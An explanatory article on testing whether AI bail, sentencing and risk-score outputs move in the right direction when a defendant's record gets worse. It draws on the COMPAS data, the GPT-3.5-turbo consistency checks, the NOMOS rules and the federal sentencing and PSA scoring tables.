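# Testing whether AI bail and sentencing judgments move in the right direction when the facts get worse

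## How a test can find errors without knowing the right decision

A monotonicity check tests AI systems that make, or help make, decisions about people accused of crimes. The tester changes one fact in a case so that the defendant's position is clearly worse or clearly better, leaves everything else alone, and checks whether the system's output moves in the right direction or stays the same. Suppose a 24-year-old man with two earlier convictions faces a burglary charge. The tester asks the system whether he should go free until his trial, and the output is no. When the tester adds one felony (a more serious class of crime in American law than a misdemeanor) to his record and asks again, the output changes to yes.

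If a model denies a man bail but grants it when the only change is an extra felony, at least one of the two decisions is wrong, and we can tell this without knowing whether he should get bail. A judge might think the extra felony too minor to matter, but could not give it as a reason to release him. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, found reversals of this kind in a small share of the bail decisions they drew from GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI language model now several generations old.

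### Bail, sentences and risk scores

Bail is the conditional release of an accused person before trial, usually on a promise to return to court and sometimes with money as well. In American federal courts, the judge can release the defendant on a promise or an unsecured bond, release them under other conditions, or order detention. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Release And Detention Pending Judicial Proceedings (18 U.S.C. 3141 Et Seq.)*, an archived manual for prosecutors, lists what the judge must weigh: the nature of the offense, the strength of the evidence, the defendant's history (including any criminal record and record of court appearances), and the danger that release would pose to others. The judge must predict what the defendant will do if released, before any court has found them guilty.

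A court gives a sentence after a guilty finding or plea. The Office for Victims of Crime's *Glossary of Legal Terms* defines a sentence as the length and conditions of the punishment. A risk score is a number or category that estimates how likely a person is to reoffend or to miss court. The score does not determine the decision by itself, but *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020) reports that judges, correctional authorities and parole boards now routinely consult such scores.

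None of these outputs has a known right answer to check it against. Even a risk score can't always be checked by waiting to see what the defendant does, because if a judge detains the defendant, no one can observe what they would have done if released. Steging and Zbiegień (2026), in *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, studied 90,732 court cases from Pennsylvania. Of the defendants whom judges had denied bail, 0.01% failed to appear in court, typically because of an escape or a death. The figure is that low because they were in jail, so it doesn't show how many would have appeared if they had been free. The released defendants can't simply stand in for the jailed ones, because judges did not choose at random whom to release. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, after a paper, *The Selective Labels Problem*, that explains it with the same example.

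Researchers can fill in the missing outcomes by assuming that every detained defendant would have appeared in court, by assuming that none would have, or by using the outcomes of similar defendants who were released. Steging and Zbiegień compared five such methods, all of which rest on assumptions that nobody can verify. The choice of method changed the predictions more than the choice of machine-learning model did.

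In sentencing, no later event can show that four years was correct and five was not. Judges' actual decisions are also a poor standard because they are inconsistent. The economists Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan wrote in 2021 that different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently, and that a single judge's treatment of cases varies from day to day.

### From a relation between cases to a relation between answers

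The way around this is to stop grading single answers. Fluri and colleagues begin with a model *f* and a set of inputs whose true answers exist but are unknown. Suppose the inputs stand in some relation *P* that a human can verify. Suppose also that whenever *P* holds among the inputs, a relation *Q* must hold among the true answers. The model is then consistent if, for all inputs,

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

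True answers always satisfy *Q*, so if the model's outputs break *Q*, at least one of them is wrong. The test cannot identify which one. For example, a sports forecasting model that gave Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup should have given it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage, because a team must do that to win. If the model gave 40% instead, at least one of the two forecasts was wrong, and anyone could know this years before the tournament.

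For a monotonicity check, let x be the original case and x′ an edited copy that differs only in the fact under test. Together they form a *case pair*. Write x ≼ x′ when that fact is at least as bad for the defendant in the copy as in the original, and let f give the severity of the output, with 0 for release and 1 for refusal. The rule is

x ≼ x′ ⟹ f(x) ≤ f(x′)

and a function that obeys it is monotone. With months of prison or bands of risk in place of 0 and 1, the same line covers sentences and risk scores. A *violation* is a pair in which the clearly worse case gets the more lenient output.

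In the opening example, f(x) = 1 and f(x′) = 0, which violates the rule that f(x) ≤ f(x′). At least one of the two answers must be wrong, because the rule allows only three combinations of correct answers. If the man should be released in both versions, the system's first answer was wrong. If he should be refused bail in both, its second answer was wrong. If he should be released in the original but refused bail with the extra felony, both answers were wrong.

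The talk of a "true answer" may seem out of place in law, where perhaps no single right decision exists. But the argument needs less than that. Put in its place any bail policy that a court could defend. Strict and lenient judges draw the line at different points, yet so long as none of them draws it where an extra felony helps the defendant, all their policies obey the rule, and the system's pair of answers fits none of them. What the check requires is agreement about direction, which is much easier to get than agreement about outcomes. (Some facts can lawfully push a decision either way, and for those the check is no use.)

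The expected direction is also more certain for some outputs than for others. Earlier studies had asked people and language models whether a defendant would commit another crime within two years. Fluri and colleagues asked instead whether the defendant should get bail. Their reason was that releasing someone because the record got worse is unfair and illogical, and so an error, whatever the facts about crime. Whether one more offense raises the chance of reoffending is an empirical question, and it is conceivable, though unlikely, that beyond some number of crimes the chance goes down. Calling a reversed risk score an error therefore depends on the very plausible assumption that this doesn't happen.

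The sign ≤ makes the rule a *weak order*, in which equal outputs pass. A *strict order*, with < in its place, would require the worse case to get a harsher output every time. That doesn't work for bail, because if the court refuses bail in the milder case, there is no harsher output for the worse one. A strict order makes more sense for a sentence in months, but it still fails when the milder case already gets the statutory maximum. *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (Christakis, Eniser and colleagues, 2022) used the weak form for risk bands of low, medium and high, where more felonies must not lower the band but need not raise it. A system that refuses bail to everybody passes every test of the weak form, so a tester also has to check how often relevant facts change the output.

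Another reason a passed check is weak evidence is that a system that releases the man in both versions obeys the rule even if he should have stayed in jail in both. A single violation shows that a model is inconsistent, but for most properties it is hard to prove that a model has no violations across all possible inputs. Fluri and colleagues mostly keep to rules that hold without exception, so that each violation is a real fault, and accept that they will miss other faults.

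A monotonicity check differs from an invariance test, which changes something that should make no difference and requires the output to stay the same. The change might be rewording a case without altering its content, or switching the defendant's race, and many measures of fairness work this way. An invariance test counts any change of answer as a failure, while a monotonicity check counts only a change in the wrong direction. A system that decided bail by tossing a fair coin would change its answer on half of all pairs, and so fail an invariance test half the time. It would fail a monotonicity check on only a quarter of pairs, where it refused bail in the better case and granted it in the worse one. The monotonicity check misses the other quarter, but it can test the facts that are supposed to matter, which an invariance test cannot.

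### Metamorphic testing and the COMPAS data

Software engineers have long had to test programs without knowing the correct output. A test oracle is a mechanism for determining whether a program's output is correct, and many programs lack one. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) give the example of a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. In a large network, it is infeasible to confirm that the route is the shortest. But if every link runs both ways, the shortest distance from x to y must equal the shortest distance from y to x. The tester can therefore run the program in both directions, and if the distances differ, the program has a bug.

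This is a metamorphic test, which checks a known relation between outputs on related inputs instead of checking each output against a right answer. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 93 studies, calls the starting input the source and the altered one the follow-up. A violation reveals a fault only if the relation is a *necessary* property of a correct program. In a bail test, the original case is the source and the copy with the extra felony is the follow-up, so the test is valid only if a felony can never count in a defendant's favor.

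These tests always need more than one run. In an example from Christakis and colleagues, one query shows whether a bank's model refuses loans to people with no income, but checking whether a lower income ever turns a refusal into a loan takes two. Nobody has to label anything by hand, so it is easy to run many of these tests. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) ran about 560,000 of them on three language models, using 36 relations.

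Much of this research uses records of real defendants from Broward County, Florida. The county used COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial risk-scoring tool, mainly to decide whom to release before trial. In 2016 the investigative newsroom ProPublica published the scores of everyone assessed there in 2013 and 2014, matched to public criminal records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes 11,757 people assessed before trial and scored from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 is low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. For most of the analysis, recidivism means a new arrest within two years, which is not quite the same as a new crime. The records also give each person's age, sex, race, charge and number of earlier offenses, so a tester can raise or lower one entry and leave the rest unchanged.

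Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an error in ProPublica's two-year file. ProPublica dropped people assessed after April 1, 2014, because it could not follow them for two full years, but it kept those who reoffended. The file therefore has 998 too many reoffenders and a recidivism rate of 45.1% instead of the corrected 36.2%. This hardly matters for a monotonicity check on a language model, because the tester uses only the descriptions of the defendants, not what they did afterward. It matters more for a model trained on the file to predict rearrest.

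### Supervising systems more capable than their supervisors

The paper by Fluri and colleagues is mainly about scalable oversight rather than courts. AI safety researchers use that term for the problem of supervising a model when the right answer is hard or impossible to obtain, for instance because the model is better at the task than the people checking it. Chess programs had already reached that level. A human cannot tell whether the program Leela Chess Zero has judged a difficult position correctly. But anyone who knows the rules can see that rotating the board doesn't change who is winning if the position has no pawns or castling rights. On 200,000 such positions, rotations and reflections moved Leela's evaluation by more than 0.1, on a scale from −1 to 1, in 6.1% of cases, and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. These tests check that an evaluation stays the same, rather than that it moves in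 the right direction, but they share the logic of the bail test because they let a much weaker player show that a much stronger one has made a mistake.

The limits of this method are less clear. In the chess tests, letting Leela search eight times as many positions cut the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6, so errors remained. But as models get stronger and errors get rarer, a tester who samples at random will eventually struggle to find any. The researchers also hope that consistency checks could help expose a model that lies, assuming false answers are harder to keep consistent than honest ones. Neither the chess nor the bail experiments test that assumption, and the researchers acknowledge that a model could be perfectly consistent and still unsafe.

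In 2023 there were few superhuman systems outside games, so "Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks" also covers tasks where the correct answer is unknown for reasons other than superhuman performance, such as bail decisions.

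## The first experiments on bail and recidivism

The bail test on GPT-3.5-turbo followed an earlier experiment on much simpler models. In 2022 Christakis and colleagues wrote twelve rules for how a recidivism model should respond when a defendant's record changes, then used a program to search for defendants on whom two trained models violated them. They wrote the rules in NOMOS, a language they had designed for stating relations between several runs of the same model. In formal verification, such a relation is called a *k*-safety property, where *k* is the number of runs needed to expose a failure. Monotonicity is a 2-safety property because checking it requires comparing two outputs. NOMOS is not specific to courts, and Enişer (2025), in *Specifying and Fuzzing Machine-Learning Models*, later extended it to models that translate code from one programming language into another.

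### A rule in thirteen lines

One example is the rule that more felonies must not lower a defendant's risk. Line 1 declares an input, `x1`, which is a defendant from the COMPAS data. Line 2 reads the first entry in that defendant's record, the number of felonies, and stores it as `v1`. Line 3 adds a random whole number between 1 and 10 to `v1` and stores the total as `v2`. Line 4 makes `x2`, a copy of `x1` with the felony count changed to `v2`. Line 5 is a precondition, `requires v2 <= 20`, that keeps the felony count within a sensible limit.

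Lines 6 and 7 declare two outputs, `d1` and `d2`. Lines 8 to 11 are ordinary Python that runs the model on `x1` and then on `x2` and stores the two predictions. Line 12 is a comment explaining that 0 means low risk, 1 medium and 2 high. Line 13 states the requirement, `ensures d1 <= d2`.

If a defendant has two felonies and the random number is 4, the copy has six felonies and is otherwise identical. If the model rates the original as medium risk and the copy as low risk, `d1` is 1 and `d2` is 0, so the condition on line 13 is false and the program has found a violation.

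Software then translates these lines into a Python testing program, which was 5.2 to 6.3 times as long as the rules across the researchers' case studies. The program picks a defendant at random, makes the copy, and discards it if the felony count is over the limit. Otherwise, it runs the model on the original and the copy and compares the outputs. It repeats this until it has completed a set number of tests. It also removes duplicate failures, which are those produced by the same random choices. For the felony rule, those choices are the defendant and the number of added felonies. One defendant can therefore supply up to ten distinct failures, so the totals count pairs rather than people.

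### What the two risk models got wrong

Christakis and colleagues trained a neural network and a decision tree on the COMPAS data. The network was tiny by present standards, with three hidden layers and about 1,100 adjustable parameters. A decision tree is a flowchart of yes/no questions, and theirs was at most eight questions deep. The network was 74% accurate and the tree 72%.

The twelve rules covered six entries in a defendant's record: the numbers of felonies, misdemeanors, priors and other crimes, and two yes/no entries that mark the person as a recidivist or a violent recidivist. Each entry had two rules. If the tester made the entry worse, the risk must not fall, and if the tester made it better, the risk must not rise. The researchers ran 5,000 tests per rule on each model, starting from defendants they had held back from training. They repeated everything with ten random seeds (starting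 values for the random choices) and averaged the results. These are the average numbers of distinct failures per 5,000 tests:

| Entry changed | Network, entry made worse | Network, entry made better | Tree, entry made worse | Tree, entry made better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felonies | 42.9 | 0.0 | 3.5 | 0.0 |
| Misdemeanors | 619.7 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Priors | 0.5 | 0.0 | 90.0 | 97.2 |
| Other crimes | 289.0 | 3.0 | 91.1 | 8.0 |
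| Recidivist | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Violent recidivist | 0.9 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 |

The network broke seven of the twelve rules, with 960.0 distinct failures, and the tree broke six, with 294.8. With 5,000 tests per rule, or 60,000 in total, the overall failure rates are about 1.6% for the network and 0.5% for the tree.

Those averages combine very different results. The network failed at least 12% of the time when the tester added misdemeanors, but only about five times in 50,000 tests when the tester added priors. At least half of the ten runs for priors therefore had no failures, and a tester who did only one run could easily have reported that the network satisfies that rule. The number of broken rules a tester finds depends partly on how many tests they run.

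The more accurate model had more than three times as many failures, and Christakis and colleagues point out that even a perfectly accurate model could break a rule that a less accurate one obeys. This can happen because accuracy measures how a model does on real defendants, while the tests also use invented ones, such as a copy of a defendant with eight extra misdemeanors.

Models trained on data other than criminal records failed too. The same researchers trained a neural network and a decision tree on German credit data and wrote ten rules for them, such as that longer employment must not make a person less likely to get credit. Each model broke six of the ten. It seems that models trained in the ordinary way, without a constraint on direction, will often move in the wrong direction in some cases.

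### Why adding and removing offenses gave different results

The oddest figures in the table are the network's for misdemeanors, with 619.7 failures when the tester adds them and 4.0 when the tester removes them. The two rules are logically equivalent, so a model that satisfied one on every possible input would also satisfy the other. If a man with one misdemeanor is rated medium risk and the same man with six is rated low risk, that pair is a violation whether the tester started at one and added five or started at six and removed five. The gap must therefore come from where the tests start, which is always a real defendant, and from how many misdemeanors they add or remove.

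The paper does not explain the gap, so what follows is inference. ProPublica's file has separate columns for juvenile felonies, juvenile misdemeanors and prior crimes, and the "felonies" and "misdemeanors" in the NOMOS rules are probably the juvenile ones. Most adult defendants likely have none. If so, the tester can remove few offenses, and those removals yield few distinct pairs. But adding offenses can turn a person with no juvenile misdemeanors into a person with ten, and the training data must contain very few such people. A neural network's prediction for such a record depends on how the network happens to extend the pattern it learned from ordinary records, and ordinary training does not prevent the predicted risk from falling as the number of offenses rises.

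The tree's results only partly fit this account. Once a count is past the tree's last threshold, adding more doesn't change the prediction, so a tree can't keep moving in the wrong direction as a network can. That may be why it had no failures on misdemeanors, although it may also have made little use of them. For other crimes, though, the tree had 91.1 failures for adding and 8.0 for removing. A single threshold just above zero where the prediction moves the wrong way would produce this imbalance if most defendants start at zero. For priors, the tree failed about equally often in both directions, so the threshold is probably in the middle of the normal range, with many real defendants on either side.

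If this is right, many of the 619.7 failures involve records that hardly anyone has. They are still faults, and a court can't count on every defendant being typical, but the total probably makes the network look worse on typical defendants than it is.

A tester could also make the opposite mistake by only removing felonies, which would have shown nothing wrong with the network, although adding them exposed 42.9 failures per run. Christakis and colleagues suggest that the training data was enough to make some of the unbroken rules hold. On the COMPAS data, this can only refer to the rules for removing felonies and for removing the violent-recidivist mark. Those rules hold at most for defendants like those in the data, since both models broke the corresponding rules for adding felonies and adding the mark.

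The two rules about the recidivist entry held because that entry almost never affected either model's output, which left few cases where the output could move in the wrong direction.

In *Lazy Testing of Machine-Learning Models*, Isychev, Wüstholz and Christakis later reran the NOMOS rules with a tool that skips the model's second run when the first has already settled the result. If the original defendant is rated low risk, for example, the copy with more felonies can't be rated any lower, so the test must pass. On the COMPAS rules, the tool skipped an average of 534.1 runs per 1,000 tests, which means that more than half of the tests could not fail after the first answer. The failure rate among the remaining tests was about twice the overall rate. The tool found as many failures as before, and testing was faster by a median of 33% across all 32 NOMOS rules, including those unrelated to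 criminal records.

### Asking GPT-3.5-turbo about bail

The 2022 models took a row of numbers and returned a risk band. Fluri and colleagues tried the same kind of test on a general-purpose language model that read an English description of the defendant. They name the NOMOS paper among the closest earlier work.

The researchers took 1,560 suspects from the COMPAS data and made ten altered versions of each, five with a worse record and five with a better one. For each version, they picked one or two of four facts at random: the charge, the number of prior crimes, the number of juvenile misdemeanor charges and the number of juvenile felony charges. They made those facts slightly worse or better by adding or removing offenses, or by replacing a felony charge with a misdemeanor charge or vice versa. Age and sex stayed the same. This produced 15,600 pairs, each consisting of an original and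 an altered version.

Strictly, the cases in a pair should differ in only one fact, but some of these pairs differ in two. Both changes push the answer in the same direction, so the expected direction is still clear, but a violation can't be traced to either change alone. Some of the edits were also large. The researchers' example of a milder charge replaces a murder with a small theft, and a difference that large should be much easier for a model to get right than one extra misdemeanor.

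The prompt began with instructions for the model to act as an expert legal assistant to a judge, reason only from the information provided, think through several factors before deciding, and finish with YES or NO on the last line. Next was a description template filled in from the data with the suspect's sex and age, the charge, whether it was a felony or a misdemeanor, the number of prior convictions, and the two juvenile counts. The final question was whether the person should be released on bail.

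This is a very incomplete picture of a bail hearing. American federal judges must also weigh the strength of the evidence and the defendant's record of appearing in court, and the model was given neither. The logic of the test still holds because the original and altered versions omit the same information, but the omissions limit how far the results apply to a system that reads a full case file.

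The description came, with small changes, from earlier studies, which asked about reoffending within two years. Fluri and colleagues preferred to ask about bail because the right direction for that answer doesn't depend on empirical facts about crime, which makes it easier to call a violation an error. They also ran the original question and saw similar inconsistencies, assuming that risk rises with the number and seriousness of crimes. They give no figures for this test, but the violations do not seem to depend on asking about bail.

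The model did not always give a yes or a no, so the researchers scored its replies as YES, NO or UNDECIDED. They counted the model's answers about a suspect as inconsistent if any altered version of the case moved the answer in the wrong direction. For instance, if the original answer was NO, a single YES or UNDECIDED on a version with worse facts was enough. They ran the experiment at two temperatures (the temperature sets how random the model's choice of words is, and 0 is the lowest setting). The bail experiment and a larger one on forecasting together cost less than $2,000 in OpenAI fees.

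| Temperature | Inconsistent suspects | Share of 1,560 | Flips from YES to NO | Flips from NO to YES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78 | 5.00% | 7 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 21 | 1.35% | 1 | 1 |

The last two columns show the outright flips, where a clear yes became a clear no or the reverse. There were ten at temperature 0 (0.6% of suspects) and two at temperature 0.5 (0.1%).

### What the 5% measures

The 5% is the share of suspects with at least one violation, and each suspect had several chances to produce one. A violation could occur on any of the five worse versions if the suspect was first refused bail, or on any of the five better versions if bail was first granted. If every original answer was a clear yes or no, a violation was possible in 7,800 of the 15,600 pairs. The 78 suspects account for between 78 and 390 violating pairs, so the rate per pair is between 1% and 5% of those 7,800. With one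 worse and one better version of each suspect instead of five, the share of suspects with a violation might have been as low as 1%.

In 68 of the 78 cases, the violation involved an undecided answer, although the model had been told to answer yes or no every time. Whether these cases are also errors of direction depends on what "undecided" meant. If the model refuses bail to a suspect and then, after an extra felony is added, leaves the matter to the judge, it has become more lenient toward the worse record, and the researchers are right to count the case. But if the model was sometimes undecided for reasons unrelated to the suspect, some of the 68 show only that it was erratic. The other ten cases, which involved only yes or no answers, are clear errors of direction.

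It is also uncertain which way the 78 cases went. In the main text, Fluri and colleagues describe the 5% as cases in which the model had denied bail and then changed its decision when the record got worse. The appendix describes them more broadly as cases where the answer moved in the wrong direction, and only this description fits the table. Seven of the ten outright flips went from granting bail (YES) to denying it (NO), which is an error only if the record got better. The abstract features the more shocking kind of error, in which a defendant gets bail only after the researchers add a felony. At temperature 0, the model changed outright from refusal to release for three of the 1,560 suspects (0.2%), and the added fact may not have been a felony in all three.

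The number of inconsistent suspects fell from 78 to 21 when the temperature went up, even though more randomness should produce more accidental reversals. The outright flips fell too, so a change in the number of undecided answers can't be the whole reason. A drop this large among the same 1,560 suspects also can't be put down to luck. Fluri and colleagues don't explain it. In their forecasting experiments they asked each question several times and took the median answer. Doing something similar here at temperature 0.5 would have smoothed out stray replies, but it is not clear whether they did. They also don't report how often the model changed its answer when the suspect stayed the same, so it is impossible to tell how many of the 78 are noise.

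The paper says that both GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 were prompted for bail decisions, but the table has rows only for GPT-3.5-turbo. Results for GPT-4 would have helped show whether more capable models make fewer of these errors. GPT-4 was clearly more consistent than GPT-3.5-turbo on most of the paper's forecasting checks. Results from either model don't show how current models would do.

### Why the rate was low

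Fluri and colleagues found far fewer violations for bail than for forecasting, and they think this is because each bail case contains few facts. When a suspect is described only by a charge and a few counts, a model can easily follow a simple rule, and simple rules tend to be consistent even when they are legally unsound.

Their other legal experiment gives some support to the idea that richer input leaves more room for inconsistency. It used a model that reads the facts of a European Court of Human Rights case, listed in ordinary prose, and predicts whether there was a breach of the European Convention on Human Rights. The researchers reworded the fact to which the model gave the most weight, without changing its meaning. This reversed half of the model's predictions of no breach. The comparison is loose, though, because this experiment used a different model and targeted the fact most likely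 to affect its prediction. When the researchers reworded a randomly chosen fact, the model was very consistent, and its prediction changed only where the original probability was close to 50%.

The NOMOS results suggest that having few inputs isn't enough to prevent failures. The 2022 network also had few inputs, and it failed at least 12% of the tests with added misdemeanors. Those tests may have added as many as ten offenses at once, as the felony rule did, while the bail experiment mostly made slight changes, so the size of the edit may matter as much as the number of inputs.

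The low violation rate could also mean that GPT-3.5-turbo gave nearly everyone the same answer. The table doesn't show how many of the 1,560 suspects got bail, or how often a worse record changed the answer from yes to no, as it sometimes should. Without those numbers, we can't tell whether criminal records affected the model's answers in a sensible way or had little effect on them.

### Whether a single violation is disqualifying

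Fluri and colleagues call the rate of outright flips low but still regard it as disqualifying. They consider a system "inherently unacceptable" in any real deployment if even one accused person could be better off for having committed more crimes.

A violation proves that the model got something wrong, but that alone doesn't justify a ban. Human judges are inconsistent too, so a standard that ruled out a system for a single reversal would probably rule out most judges, and someone still has to decide who is released before trial. The practical harm therefore depends on how often reversals happen, who or what would otherwise make the decision, and what the court does with the model's answer.

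Even a low rate of reversals could affect many defendants, because courts handle so many cases. If ten reversals in 1,560 were typical, the 90,732 Pennsylvania cases that Steging and Zbiegień studied would include about 580 defendants for whom the answer would move in the wrong direction if their record were changed. Not all of them would be harmed, because the wrong answer may be the one given for the imaginary, altered version of the defendant. Real people are harmed when the wrong answer is about them, or when two actual defendants resemble the pair and the one with the longer record is released.

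Keeping a judge in charge helps less than one might hope, because a judge who reviews the model's advice sees only one answer about one defendant. If the model refuses bail to someone it would have released with an extra felony on their record, the judge cannot tell that from the file. Undecided answers are less worrying, because they would presumably send the case to the judge. Even so, a defendant whom the system refuses outright has a fair complaint if someone with a worse record gets a judge's full attention.

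The zero-tolerance view is stronger as a claim about evidence than as a claim about harm. The check detects only errors that reverse the direction of a judgment, so a few reversals may come with many more errors that it misses. On that reading, ten reversals are a good reason to distrust the other 1,550 answers, even if the ten themselves do little harm.

What to do about that distrust depends on the alternative to the language model. The bail experiment had no human participants, so it cannot show whether GPT-3.5-turbo was worse than a human judge in this respect. The comparison with a purpose-built risk model is easier, because designers can build one in which an extra felony never lowers the score. A court with access to such a model would need some other advantage from the language model before it accepted even three reversals in 1,560.

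## Choosing facts whose direction the law fixes

Both experiments based their expected directions on the common-sense assumption that more crimes, or more serious ones, should never help a defendant. The assumption is usually right, but it occasionally conflicts with the official rules. Courts in several American states use a pretrial risk tool called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), under which a defendant's score can fall when one of the misdemeanors on their record becomes a felony. A tester who relied on common sense would wrongly report a fault in a program that applied those rules correctly.

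Taking the direction from a legal text is safer. The text may support a strict order, a weak order or none, and this can differ between outputs. For example, a rule may fix which way a recommended range moves but not which way the judge's sentence moves.

### A worked example from the federal sentencing table

Federal judges in the United States start from a 258-box grid, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Sentencing Process*. Its 43 rows are offense levels, which depend on the crime and how the defendant committed it, and its six columns are criminal history categories, from I to VI. Each box gives an advisory range in months of imprisonment, and the judge must weigh other factors before choosing a sentence. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026) moved the grid into a new guideline, §5A1.1, on November 1, 2026, without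 changing its numbers.

A defendant's criminal history category depends on points for earlier sentences. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Annotated 2025 Chapter 4* (2025), a prison sentence of more than 13 months adds 3 points, a shorter one of at least 60 days adds 2, and any other sentence, such as probation or a fine, adds 1. According to the commentary, a defendant with a criminal record deserves more punishment than a first offender because the defendant is more culpable.

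In this example, a defendant at offense level 20 starts with a single sentence of probation on their record, and we add earlier sentences one at a time. The added sentences are recent, the defendant received each on a separate occasion, and no special rule for career offenders applies. The ranges below come from the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing Table* (2025).

| Sentence added to the record | Total points | Category | Range (months) | Months shared with the row above |
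|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one sentence of probation) | 1 | I | 33–41 | n/a |
| Six months in jail | 3 | II | 37–46 | 37–41 |
| Probation | 4 | III | 41–51 | 41–46 |
| Probation | 5 | III | 41–51 | All |
| Two years in prison | 8 | IV | 51–63 | 51 only |
| Two years in prison | 11 | V | 63–78 | 63 only |
| Two years in prison | 14 | VI | 70–87 | 70–78 |
| Two years in prison | 17 | VI | 70–87 | All |

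Adding sentences never lowers either end of the range at any of the 43 offense levels. The table therefore supports a weak order, in which the range rises or stays the same, but not a strict one, because two of the added sentences leave the defendant in the same category. At offense levels 1, 42 and 43, even a change of category leaves the range unchanged, since all six boxes in the row are identical.

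The order on the sentence itself is weaker still. A judge could give this defendant 44 months in either category II or category III, because both ranges include it. Neighboring ranges share at least one month in every row of the table, so moving up one category never guarantees a longer sentence. Moving up two categories sometimes does, but only if the judge stays within the ranges, which the law does not require. At level 20, for example, the range for category II ends at 46 months and the range for category IV starts at 51.

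Suppose a system gives 46 months in category II and 41 in category III. This should count as a violation even though both sentences are within their ranges. The ranges leave room for differences between defendants that the table ignores, and the two cases in a pair have no such differences. The only new fact is the extra prior sentence on the defendant's record, which the commentary treats as a reason for more punishment, so it can't justify taking five months off.

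### Caps and expiry periods

Under the point rules, some added convictions add no points. The U.S. Sentencing Commission allows at most four points from one-point sentences, so a fifth sentence of probation has no effect. Sentences of more than 13 months stop counting if the court imposed them over 15 years before the current offense began, unless the defendant was still in prison for them during those 15 years. Other sentences stop counting after ten years. If a defendant had no arrest between two earlier crimes and was sentenced for both on the same day, the two sentences usually count as one. Foreign, tribal and expunged convictions don't count.

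Some facts matter only in combination with others. Committing the crime while on probation adds a point only for defendants who already have at least seven, even though it sounds aggravating in every case.

A tester who adds "one conviction for theft" without a date or a sentence can't know whether the rules would add three points or none. The weak order still holds, because these limits can reduce the added points to zero but never below it. An expired conviction can still raise the range without adding a point, so the tester shouldn't require the output to stay the same. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Primer on Criminal History* (2026) notes that the rules for armed career criminals and for repeat sex offenders against minors have no such time limits.

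A defendant's first criminal history point can also affect the guideline range, even though zero points and one point both fall in category I, because the guidelines lower the offense level of certain defendants who have none. In fiscal year 2025, this reduction applied in 17,341 of 61,245 cases (28.3%), according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission. To keep the offense level fixed, the worked example began with a defendant who had one point.

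### Pretrial scoring rules

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses nine facts about a defendant. It scores the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest, each from 1 to 6, and gives a yes/no flag for the risk of a violent arrest. The points appear in *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), a guide from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR).

The limits produce a weak order here too. A felony conviction adds one point to the new-arrest total, and a second felony adds nothing, because it only matters whether the defendant has any. One or two violent convictions add one further point, and three or more add two. A missed hearing in the past two years adds two points to the missed-court total, and an older one adds one.

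The tool then gives some different point totals the same score. A defendant with one conviction and one recent missed hearing has three missed-court points, which convert to a score of 4. A pending charge raises the total to four points, but the score stays at 4. Lovins and Magnuson (2026), in *Evidence to Move Forward*, explain that the tool's developers found no discernible difference in court attendance between people with three points and people with four.

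The rules fix no direction for facts outside the nine, so the score must stay the same when those facts change. Under APPR's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022), neither a juvenile record nor whether the current charge is a felony or a misdemeanor affects the score. Fluri and colleagues changed the charge level, among other facts, in their bail experiment. Their test was reasonable for a bail decision, but it would make no sense for a program that calculates PSA scores.

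These directions apply to the score, not necessarily to the defendant's behavior. *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025) examined 10,872 felony cases in New Mexico and found that 90% of defendants with the lowest missed-court score came to court, compared with 48.5% of those with the highest. The score as a whole tracks behavior, but the paper also cites an earlier study of another New Mexico district in which the age-related items had almost no correlation with what defendants did.

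The scores also don't fix the direction of every decision that judges make with them. Lovins and Magnuson report that judges in Multnomah County, Oregon, use the PSA to choose how closely to monitor the people they release, not to decide whom to detain. The county's rules could support a test of monitoring levels, but a test of detention has to rely on the bail statute. The federal bail statute lists the defendant's record among the things to weigh but assigns it no points, so it supports a weak order at most.

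### Replacing one fact with another

Adding a felony to a record is a simpler change than turning a misdemeanor into a felony. The second change removes one conviction and adds another, so its direction depends on which conviction counts more.

The PSA can lower a defendant's new-arrest score when their record gets worse. A defendant with one felony conviction, one misdemeanor conviction and one recent missed hearing gets a point for each, if neither conviction was violent or led to jail. Those three points convert to a score of 3. If the misdemeanor becomes a second felony, the defendant loses the misdemeanor point and gains none, because the PSA gives one point for any number of felonies. The total drops to two points and the score to 2.

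Replacing a pending charge with a conviction can also lower the score, even though proven guilt seems worse than an accusation. A charge that was pending at the time of arrest adds three points to the new-arrest total, while a nonviolent felony conviction that led only to probation adds one. The weights reflect how strongly each fact predicts a new arrest, not how serious it is. Adding a conviction and leaving everything else in place never lowers a PSA score, so a tester can safely add facts but should avoid replacing them.

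Federal criminal history points don't follow the felony label either. A felony that led to probation adds one point, while a misdemeanor that led to three months in jail adds two. The U.S. Sentencing Commission chose to count the length of past sentences because definitions of offenses differ so much between jurisdictions. If the tester keeps the past sentence the same and changes only the label from misdemeanor to felony, the points stay the same or rise. This is because all felonies count, while some misdemeanors, such as trespassing and disorderly conduct, usually count only if they led to more than a year of probation or at least 30 days in jail.

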